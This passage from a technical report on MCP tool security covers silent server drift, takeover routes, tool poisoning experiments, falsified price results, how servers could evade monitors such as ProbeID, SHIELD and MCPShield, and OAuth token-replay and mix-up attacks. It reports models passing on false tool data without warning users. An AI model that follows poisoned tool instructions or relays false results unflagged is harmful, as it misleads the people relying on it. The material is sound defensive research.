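A second tool called `get_price` would then cause no confusion, because the same name with a different provider makes a different pair. The rule in the third step is needed for hostile tools with unrelated names. In the experiment, models chose such tools because of their descriptions and input formats, and a label alone would not prevent that. The host has to exclude these tools before the model chooses, or reject the choice afterwards.

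The rule limits part of MCP's appeal, which is that a model can find a suitable tool without the user saying where to look. If an employee asks for a price and neither the request nor company policy names a provider, the host has none to enforce. It could ask the employee to choose one, or allow any provider on an approved list, but someone must draw up the list. This extra work is reasonable for prices that trigger sales and probably excessive for a casual question about the weather.

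Anbiaee and colleagues suggest several ways to build such a system, including signed tool definitions and stable identifiers, but tested none of them. Their experiment gives strong evidence that names and descriptions are a poor substitute for identity, but it did not measure how much a provider label would help in practice. The label would also be only as reliable as the address the employee confirmed in the first step.

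## Servers that change after approval: the August 2026 registry census

Even if the employee has confirmed the price server's address with its provider, the company has approved the server only as it was that day. Silent drift is a change in what a server offers or where it runs that reaches users without notice while the server's name stays the same.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) of Texas Tech University measured how often servers in the official MCP Registry change after approval. Kraishan downloaded every entry in August 2026, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Publishers cannot edit a version's entry after publishing it, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. They must publish a new version instead, so anyone can compare the old and new entries.

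### How the census compared versions

Only 8,900 of the servers had more than one version. Kraishan compared each of their versions with the next, a total of 37,160 pairs, and looked for differences in the description, the packages that users install and the addresses of remote servers. An additive change offered something new alongside the old, such as a second package. A breaking change withdrew a package or an address. Kraishan called a change silent if every identifier stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed, as when the publisher rewrote the description or moved the remote address to a different host.

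Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed what they advertised at least once, and 40.6% did so silently. The table lists the most common changes, along with moves to another host. A server can appear in several rows.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
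| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. About nine in ten of the servers it covers had a rewritten description, and Kraishan's method counts every rewrite as silent, even a corrected spelling mistake. This description is a summary of at most 100 characters for people browsing the registry, and the model reads a different one in the tool definition. The percentages also leave out servers with a single version. With those included, about 21% of servers in the registry changed at least one thing Kraishan measured.

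Bharti (2026) got a similar result in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, which tracked the same registry for 89 days, until late July 2026. About three-quarters of the entries never changed, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes.

The 370 servers that moved to another host are a more serious concern, because their users may now be sending requests to somebody else's machine. Kraishan calls this the closest visible equivalent of a "rug pull", an attack in which a server gains users' trust and then turns hostile. But Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves was malicious, and expects most to be routine migrations, such as a provider changing cloud companies. An attacker who took over the publisher's account would leave the same trace in the registry as an honest provider who moved, so neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a takeover from a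 migration.

The change may not affect existing users immediately. A client that stored the old address at installation will keep using it until someone changes the settings, while a client that looks up the server in the registry again will connect to the new host. The protocol does not notify the user in either case.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. The registry does not record when anyone installed a server, so the data do not support Kraishan's conclusion that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed that day. Developers probably made many of these early changes to correct new listings.

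### Changes that leave no trace in the registry

None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. The provider of the price server could therefore rewrite the description of `get_price`, or add an input to the tool, without publishing a new version in the registry. The provider could also change how the tool calculates its answer without changing the definition. The census would miss both kinds of change, so it probably understates how much servers change.

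Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions with each version and treat a move to another host as a change that needs the user's consent. These measures would reveal a rewritten tool definition, but not a change in how the tool calculates its results if the definition stays the same.

### Drift and weak code

Kraishan also collected source code for 14,353 servers and searched it with 31 text patterns for eight kinds of weakness. Kraishan could compare the results with the record of drift for 6,699 servers that had several versions. Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding that the other servers had (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). The odds are the number of servers with such a finding divided by the number without one. If 10% of the other servers had a finding, a ratio of 2.96 would mean that about 25% of the servers with silent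 drift had one.

This correlation does not show that drifting servers are hostile. Most of the high-severity findings were servers open to the network without authentication, which Kraishan traces mainly to unsafe default settings. Kraishan attributes the correlation to developers with a less careful process, who tend both to change their listings and to leave such weaknesses in their code. Program size may also contribute, since larger programs had more findings and the ratio does not adjust for size.

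Many findings were also false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged 165 to be real, a precision of 56%. Precision was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version but only 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the server. Correcting for these errors lowers the share of scanned servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The odds ratio of 2.96 uses the uncorrected findings.

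The scan found no tool poisoning, the practice of hiding instructions to the model in a tool definition. With no cases in 14,353 servers, the statistical upper limit on its prevalence is about 0.03%, assuming the scanner would recognise poisoning wherever it occurred. The scanner's patterns matched openly worded instructions like those in published demonstrations and would miss disguised ones. Kraishan also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and a remote server may run different code from what its provider publishes.

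Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions in four other registries. Most of these servers were demonstrations, so crude poisoning seems to be rare. But a dishonest operator of a price server doesn't need to poison its description, because they can just return a lower price.

### Three routes to a takeover

An attacker can take over an approved server by changing its package, buying its expired domain or breaking into its host. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an attacker who takes over the account of a calculator server's maintainer six months after a developer approved the server, then publishes a changed version under the same name. The developer of `postmark-mcp` already controlled the package, so he didn't need to steal an account. A changed package reaches existing users when they update or reinstall it, or the next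 time it starts if their settings request the latest version.

Li and Gao found several ways in which outsiders could have gained this control in 2025. Some developers had left their own GitHub access tokens in the example settings they posted on MCP.so. Li and Gao found nine such tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025 and could have let a stranger rewrite the developer's server. They also found 212 listed servers whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts and 304 whose owners had renamed them. Other people can claim the old account names, though they must wait 90 days if the account was deleted. The new holder could put a different program at the old location, and anyone who followed the registry's link would then install it. Li and Gao did not report that anyone had used these tokens or account names in an attack.

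An attacker who buys a remote server's expired domain can take over the server without touching the original program. The attacker can get a valid certificate and run a new server at the address that clients already use. The attacker could probably also pass the official registry's domain check and publish new versions of the original listing.

According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security company Infoblox counted roughly 65,000 expired domains that were registered again each day in the first half of 2026. The count covers domains of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often MCP servers lose theirs. An attacker who buys the expired domain of a package owner's email address could also take control of the package by receiving the password-reset emails for the owner's account. The Hacker News reported that PyPI, a public registry of Python packages, withdrew verification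 from over 1,800 email addresses because their domains were expiring.

In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian discovered a flaw at Smithery that showed how much an attacker could gain by breaking into a host. Smithery lists servers and also runs some of them for their developers. Each developer submitted a settings file naming the folder from which Smithery should build the server, but Smithery did not check that the folder was inside the developer's project. GitGuardian's researchers named the folder above the project and obtained files from Smithery's build machine.

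One file contained an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran the servers. Smithery needed the token to store packaged programs, but the token also gave control of the running machines. The researchers used it to list 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers, and to run a harmless command with full administrator rights on one application. They also captured traffic to a hosted server and saw a client's secret key for a search service.

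GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. An attacker with the token could have made thousands of servers return false data without changing their names, addresses or tool definitions.

### Pinning step by step

Pinning means recording an approved server's address, code or definitions, and refusing or flagging any later change. For the price server, it could work as follows:

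1. When the employee approves the server, the client records its address and a hash of each tool definition. A hash is a short value calculated from a text or file, and in practice any edit produces a different one. For a local server, the client also records the package's version and a hash of its files.
2. Each time it connects, the client requests the definitions again, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the record. It checks a local package before starting it.
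3. If everything matches, the agent continues without interruption. If anything differs, the client blocks the server and shows the employee what has changed.
4. The employee approves the change, in which case the client records the new values, or rejects it. A user who rejects a new package can keep the old one, but a user who rejects a change to a remote server may have to stop using it.

Kraishan recommends pinning hosts and packages, and Shen and colleagues recommend pinning tool definitions. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, lists a scanner called MCP-Scan that already does part of this by enforcing pins on trusted tools.

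Pinning would stop the hijacked calculator package from replacing the approved one, and it would flag a listing that pointed to a new host. It would probably not detect the sale of an expired domain, because the address stays the same and the buyer can copy the old definitions. The client could also pin the key in the server's certificate, which a buyer would not have, but this would raise an alarm whenever an honest provider changed keys. Pinning also does not help if the server was already malicious when the user approved it.

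Even honest updates take time to review. In Bharti's data, 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days, so a company with 20 typical servers could expect to review changes to two or three of them each month. This estimate is rough because Bharti tracked registry entries, not the tool definitions that a client would pin. The agent cannot use a tool while a flagged change awaits review, and postponing an update may also postpone a security fix. If nearly every flagged change turns out to be harmless, employees may start approving changes without reading them.

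Bharti recommends rechecking a tool's description whenever its hash changes, which takes very little computation to detect. Letting small edits through would reduce the burden of rechecking but is risky, since the provider experiment showed that a tool's description can determine whether a model calls it. In Bharti's simulation, rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past caught only about 20% of later description changes among servers already in the registry.

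Pinning's main weakness is that it cannot detect changes to a remote server's code, which the client never sees. If the provider changes `get_price` to return a 24-hour average instead of the current price but leaves its definition the same, every pinned value still matches. Hashing the tool results would not help, because an unchanged price server also returns different results from one hour to the next.

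Even a pinned local package can change its behaviour. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 real servers and repeated the same calls over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers although the recorded server versions stayed the same, and none of these changes was evidence of an attack. Three were weather tools with new data to report. The answers from a tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted until they no longer resembled the originals. The other three began to return different error messages after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, because the installer was allowed to choose a newer version of a library the tools depended on.

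### Testing behaviour with ProbeID

ProbeID, the system that Chen and colleagues built, checks what a tool does instead of what its provider writes about it. When a user approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs and stores the answers as a reference. Before the agent uses the tool later, ProbeID repeats some or all of these tests and compares the answers. It first removes details that are expected to vary, such as timestamps and request numbers. It then scores each pair of answers from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and averages the scores over the *m* tests:

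distance = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₘ) / *m*

If only one server is available, ProbeID accepts it when

distance ≤ *s* + √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*m*)

where *s* is how much the genuine tool's answers varied at approval and *δ* is the accepted risk of error, which the researchers set at 5%. For a tool whose answers never vary, the limit is about 0.24 with 32 tests and 0.06 with 512. More tests therefore allow ProbeID to detect smaller changes. A server that changes only one answer in twenty has a distance of at most about 0.05 and can pass even the full set. In a separate trial, altered tools of this kind passed on 14 of 22 local tools. The researchers later devised stricter limits that caught them, but only after seeing these results.

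When several servers claim to offer the same tool, ProbeID picks the one closest to the reference, or declines to choose if the difference is too small. Chen and colleagues tested this with recorded answers from real tools and up to eight impostors that copied the genuine description but returned altered data. With eight impostors, ProbeID found the genuine tool in 95.6% of 450 trials when it was not allowed to decline, while methods that relied on descriptions did about as well as chance (one in nine). All of ProbeID's misses involved an impostor that gave the same answers as the genuine tool in every available test. A simple check for identical answers did equally well, so the advantage came from testing behaviour, not from how it was scored.

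The researchers also gave an AI agent 16 tasks that used calculators, unit converters and similar tools. They replaced the genuine servers with altered ones that had the same names and definitions. ProbeID reduced the number of tasks in which the agent received at least one wrong value from 15 to 9, and the number of calls that returned wrong values from 93 to 20. It blocked another 102 calls to altered tools and raised no false alarms when the servers were genuine. The benchmark's automated judge rated every task a success with or without the wrong values, so checking only whether the agent finished its tasks would not have revealed the errors.

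All 20 remaining wrong values came from two tools whose tests never triggered the altered behaviour. One tool calculated a property of a stored matrix, but its tests referred only to matrices that did not exist. The genuine and altered servers therefore returned the same error, and more tests of this kind would not have revealed the difference.

The protection also required 126,428 test calls, compared with about 1,300 calls by the agent. Checking for identical answers with at most 32 tests per tool needed 8,412 calls and left wrong values in 8 tasks. This was a single run with settings chosen after earlier results, so it is stronger evidence for the reduction in calls than for any improvement in protection. Every test is a real call, so a company should run tests only on tools that read data, or on a test copy of a tool that can make a sale.

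ProbeID has to keep its test inputs secret, because an attacker who learns them can answer them correctly and falsify everything else. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) describes a monitor that needs no stored set of correct answers and instead watches a server's ordinary traffic for departures from its earlier behaviour. The monitor reduced deception by servers that behaved honestly at first and later became deceptive, but its designers have not yet tested it against an attacker who changes the answers gradually to stay within the range it treats as normal.

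Prices are hard for ProbeID to check because they change even when the server does not. If the reference contains the price of ether at 9 a.m., a correct answer at noon will look like a change in the server. If ProbeID ignores the price, it will miss a false one. Past closing prices do not change, so a tool that accepted dates could be tested on them, but `get_price` accepts only an asset and a currency. Even if it accepted dates, an operator who falsified only the current price would pass the test.

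## The price tool that reports a false price

The provider decides what `get_price` returns, so an agent can reach the right provider at an address that has never changed and still get a wrong price. Result falsification means returning data that the server's operator knows is wrong.

### The 2025 experiment with ether

In an early demonstration from 2025, Song and colleagues, who also ran the study of registries and users described earlier, built a server with a tool that returned the correct dollar price of ether. The tool's definition began with an ordinary description, but then told the model to lower the price by 10% before reporting it, and presented this as a way to protect users from losses. If the tool returned $3,000, a model that followed this instruction would tell the user that ether cost $2,700.

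This is tool poisoning, because the attack works through hidden instructions to the model. The price server was the researchers' worked example. Their published rates cover all their tool-poisoning attempts, 30 for each of five models:

| Model | Attack succeeded | Model refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
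| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0% | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Average | 64.0% | 8.0% | 28.0% |

Llama seldom refused, as the last column shows, even though its low rate makes it look safe. Song and colleagues attribute that rate mainly to poor use of tools. Newer models have replaced all five, so these figures from 2025 are weak evidence of how current models respond to the same trick.

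This kind of attack also leaves evidence. A reviewer or filter can find the instructions in the tool definition, and developers can train models to ignore them. The tool result still contains the correct price, so anyone who compares it with the model's answer will see the difference.

### A wrong number in the right format

A dishonest operator can get the same effect by multiplying the price by 0.9 on the server, so the number 3,000 never reaches the company's systems. The tool definition then contains no instructions, and the result contains only a number and a currency.

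A filter for hidden instructions won't catch the false price, because "2,700" contains no instructions. For the same reason, the absence of overt poisoning in the official registry is not evidence that prices are accurate. A format check only confirms that the price is a number. An approval prompt appears before the call, so it shows only the inputs, ETH and US dollars, which are what the employee meant to send.

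Users often pay little attention to such prompts. In Song and colleagues' user study, nine of the 20 participants said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five routinely let applications run tools without asking. But even a careful employee would not catch the false price here, because it does not exist yet when the prompt appears.

Someone who reads a local server's code could find the multiplication, but the company cannot inspect a remote server this way.

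### Fabricated results and false authority

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested malicious servers in ten combinations of a host and a model. The hosts were Claude Desktop, Cursor and fast-agent, an open-source kit for building agents. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One of their servers attacked through its tool results and succeeded in all 150 trials, 15 for each combination. The hosts put the results into the model's context without filtering them, and the models passed the malicious content on to the user. This category of attack includes disinformation, such as an investment tool that gives sound advice for a time and then recommends the wrong share, but also phishing links and instructions to call other tools. The published rate does not separate them. The 100% figure shows that nothing between the server and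 the user stopped malicious output, but it does not measure how often models accept a false number.

A second server made false claims about itself. In Zhao and colleagues' illustration, a server named `official-paypal-server` runs alongside PayPal's real one, and the model infers from the name that the impostor is genuine. Attacks of this type succeeded in 94% of trials on average. The rate was 100% in seven of the ten combinations of host and model. The other three were all on fast-agent, with rates of 93% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3 and 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded every time against Gemini on Cursor, so the model alone does not explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the cause is the system prompt, the standing instructions that each host gives its model. An operator who falsifies prices can combine both methods by calling the server an official price source and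 returning the false price of 2,700.

Scanners did not make up for the models' tendency to accept tool results. Zhao and colleagues generated ten malicious servers for each of 12 attack categories and ran two popular scanners on them. One, mcp-scan, mainly checks tool descriptions and how data could flow between tools. It caught none of the ten servers that attacked through their tool results. The other, AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read the source code and settings. It caught two, and took about ten minutes and 50 cents per server.

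### Whether newer models notice

Several tests from 2026 are closer to the case of a tool that simply returns a false price. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) took real tool results and changed only the part that held the answer, without adding any instructions. They tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code to solve arithmetic problems. The adoption rate is how often false information returned by a tool ended up in the agent's final answer.

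| Tool | What the researchers changed | Adoption rate | Adoption rate when the model had been right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A fact, to a plausible wrong one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | One main claim, to a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | A number, by 1–100% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column shows that the models often gave up a correct answer because a tool contradicted it. The code results probably understate the danger for prices, because in half of those tests the researchers also flipped the number's sign. That made the error easier to notice, and no server would report a negative price for ether. When the sign was right, the models adopted about half of the wrong numbers, even on problems they had solved on their own.

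Larger models generally did better, but not reliably. The researchers gave some of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and all four adopted the false answer about half the time. More capable models have come out since and may catch more errors in arithmetic, which a model can redo for itself, but a model cannot work out today's price of ether by reasoning. In the search test, models also adopted false answers most often for facts that change quickly, as prices do.

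Some models reported the false result even though their reasoning showed doubt about it. When two Qwen models gave a wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false information warned the user. Excluding Muse Glimmer 30B, which gave warnings unusually often, the figure was 1.5%. A host could therefore catch some unflagged errors by checking the model's reasoning for signs of doubt, although the GPT models' reasoning summaries rarely mentioned any conflict.

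Six models adopted 40.2% of the corrupted code results when these came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same results. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call the tool again, so the source of the results may not explain the whole gap.

Telling models to check suspicious results and resolve conflicts with further tool calls helped a little. In tests by Yang and colleagues, adoption of false results fell from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search. Training the models to resist false results brought only small gains, and some methods made the models worse at using correct ones.

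Calling a tool again helps only if the new result is better. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks and altered the tool results but left the underlying tables intact. In one example, the tool reports the highest revenue correctly but names the wrong shop. In most of the tests, they altered only the first suitable result, so an agent that looked again would find the right data. The table shows the share of 34 numerical tasks that two models got right in three agent frameworks.

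| Framework | GPT-5.4 mini, correct results | GPT-5.4 mini, altered results | Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct results | Claude Sonnet 4.6, altered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 32% | 100% | 68% |
| smolagents | 97% | 62% | 97% | 85% |
| AutoGen | 100% | 53% | 100% | 82% |

Claude lost less accuracy than GPT in every framework. In a larger set of 118 tasks, GPT's success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. When Tao and Yin also altered later results, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. This version is closer to the ether example, because a malicious server can return 2,700 every time the agent queries it.

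*TrustShiftProbe*, which tests servers that turn hostile after several honest answers, shows most clearly how differently models treat instructions and data. Across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 88% of the time on average when the server reversed the meaning of its data, for instance by changing "in stock" to "out of stock", and 77% when it shifted the data gradually. When a server instead tried to get the agent to fetch secrets such as access keys in a single step, no model complied more than about 11% of the time. Training against injected instructions seems to have worked fairly well, but it gives little protection against a false number.

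### Dishonest operators, bad sources and missing data

An honest server can also report a price of 2,700 if its upstream exchange makes an error or an attacker breaks into the exchange. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of MCP tools, assumes this kind of server, one that runs its published code faithfully but without any guarantee that its output is true.

The remedy depends on who is at fault. If the operator is dishonest, the company should stop using the server. If the exchange is at fault, switching to another server that uses the same exchange won't correct the price. A record of what the exchange published at the time would show which is at fault, because an honest operator's server will return the same prices as the exchange, including any errors.

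Agents also handle faults badly when no attacker is involved. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into agents' tools, such as those for files and databases. Across 2,100 runs with four agents, each agent stated a wrong answer as fact in between 6% and 26% of its runs. Typically the agent had accepted the faulty data immediately and built on it. A monitor that compared the agent's claims with its tools' output and told it what to correct reduced such answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. This monitor would be less useful against a false price, because the agent's claim would match the tool's output.

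An operator can also mislead without stating anything false. Zhao and colleagues list selective omission among the ways a server can distort data. Suppose a server averages the price of ether on five exchanges, which quote 2,940, 2,970, 3,000, 3,030 and 3,060 dollars. The average is 3,000. If the operator drops the two highest quotes, the average falls to 2,970, but a reviewer who checked the remaining quotes would find them all genuine. To detect the omission, the reviewer would have to know which exchanges the server was supposed to include. If the server returns only the average, the reviewer cannot even tell how many exchanges it used.

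In *TrustShiftProbe*, some servers deleted notes on how an agent should handle sensitive data, such as instructions to redact part of a record. These omissions succeeded about 91% of the time on average, slightly more often than the outright reversals.

### Small errors and large ones

A larger error in a falsified price earns the operator more money per sale, but somebody is more likely to notice it. In Yang and colleagues' code test, models adopted 35.5% of numbers that were off by 1–100% and 24.5% of those with larger errors. Plausibility made a bigger difference in the search test, where models adopted 68.0% of plausible wrong answers and 12.6% of answers taken from an unrelated question.

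Suppose that the company in the ether example regularly sells 100 ETH directly to a buyer at the price its agent reports, and that the buyer is the operator's accomplice. Let *V* be the true value of each sale, *e* the error as a share of the price, and *q* the chance that the company catches the error before a given sale. If the company stops using the server as soon as it catches an error, it will make (1 − *q*)/*q* bad sales on average before then, so

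expected total loss = *V* × *e* × (1 − *q*)/*q*

The detection rates in this table are invented to show how the trade-off works:

| Reported price | Error | Loss per sale | Chance of detection per sale | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,970 | 1% | $3,000 | 2% | $147,000 |
| $2,700 | 10% | $30,000 | 25% | $90,000 |
| $1,500 | 50% | $150,000 | 90% | about $16,700 |

With these figures, the smallest error, 1%, costs the company the most in the long run. If the company makes only one sale, the 10% error has the largest expected loss, at $22,500, compared with $15,000 for the 50% error and $2,940 for the 1% error. A 1% error is especially hard to prove because honest sources may differ by that much at any moment.

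The operator can lower the risk further by falsifying prices only during a sale. The operator cannot tell from the inputs to `get_price` when a sale is taking place, but the accomplice knows because they are negotiating it.

Automatic monitors face the same trade-off. SHIELD, the monitor in *TrustShiftProbe*, blocks numbers that fall too far outside the usual range of a server's early answers, measured by the spread of the middle half of those values. If the middle half of recent ether prices spans 40 dollars and the limit is three times that, SHIELD would block a sudden report of 2,700 but let 2,970 through. It would also block a correct price after a real crash, when the company may most need to sell. In the financial tasks, SHIELD cut the success rate of all attacks combined from 74% to 29%. But attacks that returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price,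 still succeeded 74% of the time, down from 91%.

### Testing a server before use: MCPShield

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, describe a defence that tests a server before the agent relies on it and keeps watching it afterwards. It has three stages:

1. **Before use**, a language model reads each tool definition and invents test inputs, normally four per tool, that contain no real user data. MCPShield sends these to the server, and the model judges whether each answer fits the definition and is free of malicious content. If more than half of the answers fail, MCPShield rejects the server. Otherwise the model reviews all the answers together and decides whether to trust it.
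2. **During use**, the server runs in an isolated environment that limits which files and internet addresses it can reach. MCPShield records what the server does and blocks anything outside those limits.
3. **After use**, the model compares recent calls with the first five and scores how suspicious any change is. It repeats this review every three calls and rejects the server if the score is too high.

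The researchers tested MCPShield with six models and 76 malicious servers. On average, the agents withstood 10.05% of the attacks without it and 95.30% with it. The later stages mattered most for servers that turned hostile after several calls. Testing before use caught between 2% and 55% of these, depending on the model, but all three stages together caught between 79% and 98%.

MCPShield's false alarm rate also depended on the model. It wrongly rejected 2.35% of harmless servers when it ran on GPT-4o mini and 29.41% when it ran on Qwen3-235B, a rate at which many users would switch it off. Its tests before use consumed roughly 10 to 100 times as much text as an ordinary interaction with the server, but a company that keeps using the same server runs them only once.

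The 95.30% figure does not apply to a tool that simply returns a false price. Zhou and colleagues designed MCPShield to stop servers that harm the user's system, for example by stealing or corrupting files, and they focused on servers that users run themselves. One of their test servers did falsify results, but, as in the 2025 ether experiment, it used a tool definition that contained an instruction to the model, in this case to shift the temperature reported by a weather tool. A model can find such an instruction by reading the definition.

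A dishonest price server could pass all three stages. MCPShield marks its test calls as tests, so the operator can program the server to answer them correctly. Removing the mark would help only a little, because the server could return correct prices for its first hundred calls. Even if the server returned the false price of 2,700 during a test, the model that judges the answer has no true price to compare it with, and 2,700 fits the description of `get_price`. The isolated environment would not help either, because multiplying a price by 0.9 requires no forbidden file or connection, and a remote server runs outside that environment.

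MCPShield's review after use can detect a change in a tool's output, but the model is instructed not to treat change alone as malicious. Without that rule, MCPShield would raise an alarm whenever the market price changed.

Zhou and colleagues tested servers that behaved worse on real calls than on test calls, and MCPShield caught all of them. But those servers also returned text meant to manipulate the model judging them, and secretly wrote files or contacted outside addresses. The operator of a price server can report a false price without doing any of this. The researchers list remote servers and attackers who adapt to the defence as future work.

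## What MCP's authorization rules prove about a server

MCP's rules for logging in to a remote server deal mostly with the client's identity, so they do less to confirm that the company in the ether example has reached the right provider. They build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that publishes free prices might not require a login. Local servers that use stdio do not follow these rules and take any passwords or keys they need from the user's machine.

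### One login, step by step

Suppose the price provider charges for its data and admits only subscribers. Besides the client and the MCP server, OAuth involves an authorization server, which checks who the user is and issues access tokens. An access token is a string that the client attaches to its requests to show that it has permission. The provider may run the authorization server itself or rely on another company's. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the first login goes as follows:

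1. The client asks the price server for data without a token. The server refuses and points the client to a document listing the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The client picks one and downloads its metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and for getting tokens.
3. The client tells the authorization server which program it is.
4. The client makes up a secret and opens the login page in the employee's browser. Its request contains the price server's address and a hash of the secret. The employee logs in and agrees to give the client access.
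5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
6. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token.
7. The client repeats its original request with the token. The price server checks the token and answers.

At each step, one party proves something to another:

| Step | Who proves it | To whom | What they prove |
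|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price server | Client | It controls the address that the employee entered |
| 2 | Authorization server | Client | It controls the address that the price server named |
| 3 | Client's developer | Authorization server | They control the web page that describes the client |
| 4 | Employee | Authorization server | Who they are, and that they agree |
| 5 | Authorization server | Client | It is the one the client chose, if it sends its name |
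| 6 | Client | Authorization server | It is the program that began the login |
| 7 | Client | Price server | It has permission to use this server |

The price server proves something only in the first row, using an ordinary TLS certificate that it would have even without OAuth.

### Tokens that work at only one server

When MCP launched in November 2024, it did not require authentication for remote servers, so anyone who found a server could call its tools unless the developer had added a check. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from MCPShield's designers) traces this to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one machine. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth 2.1 and required clients to use the secret in steps 4 and 6, a technique called PKCE. A thief who intercepts the code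 in step 5 cannot exchange it for a token without the secret.

This did not stop a server from misusing a token that a client had willingly sent it. Suppose the company's agent also connects to a custody server, run by the firm that stores the company's ether and able to sell it. The news server from the earlier example is hostile, and both servers accept tokens from the same authorization server. The attack has three steps:

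1. The employee logs in to the news server, and the client sends it a genuine token.
2. The news server's operator copies the token and sends it to the custody server with an order to sell ether.
3. The custody server sees a valid token from an authorization server it trusts, and carries out the order.

The June 2025 revision added resource indicators to prevent this attack. The client must name the server it wants to use when it opens the login page and again when it collects the token. The authorization server records that server's address in the token as its audience, the only server where the token is valid. When the custody server receives the copied token, it finds the news server's address in it and must refuse the order. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) calls the underlying weakness audience confusion and notes that it occurs by default when a token isn't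 tied to one server.

The company depends on others for this protection. The custody server performs the decisive check, and the client cannot tell whether it did. The protection also requires an authorization server that supports resource indicators. Clients must send the address either way, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the token is tied to one server only if the authorization server has that support. Without it, a custody server that performs the check will reject the token because nothing shows that the token was meant for it, while one that skips the check will accept it.

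A server must not pass a client's token to another service, so the price server needs its own credentials for its upstream exchange. This keeps the exchange from mistaking the price server for the company. But the company's login covers only its connection to the price server and doesn't show where the prices come from.

The same revision separated the two kinds of server. According to Parecki (2025), who worked on the specification, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins. This lets a small provider use an established login service instead of writing its own, but the client then has one more party to identify.

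### Clients that nobody has registered

An authorization server must identify the program requesting access, partly so that it can show the employee a name to approve. Traditionally, a developer registers the program with each authorization server in advance. An MCP client often connects to servers whose providers have never heard of it, so earlier revisions of MCP recommended dynamic registration, in which the client submits its own details and receives an identifier. An attacker could use this process to register a malicious client under a well-known name.

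Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) introduced a better method, the client metadata document, that November. The client's developer publishes a web page with the client's name and the addresses where an authorization server may send codes. The page's address is the client's identifier. The authorization server downloads the page and checks that the identifier on it exactly matches the page's address. A program that claims to come from example.com must therefore point to a page on example.com. The July 2026 revision kept dynamic registration only for compatibility with older authorization servers.

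A client's metadata document cannot prove which program on an employee's computer sent a request. Desktop clients usually receive the authorization code at `localhost`, an address that means "this machine". Malware on the computer could give the address of a genuine client's document and wait for the code at `localhost`. The employee would see the genuine client's name and might approve the request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises authorization servers to show an additional warning when the code will go to `localhost`.

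### A mix-up between authorization servers

An MCP client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into handing over a code that an honest authorization server issued. Suppose the custody firm now runs its own authorization server at `login.custody.example`, and the operator of the hostile news server runs one at `login.news.example`:

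1. The employee connects the agent to the news server, which names `login.news.example` as its authorization server. The client opens the login page there.
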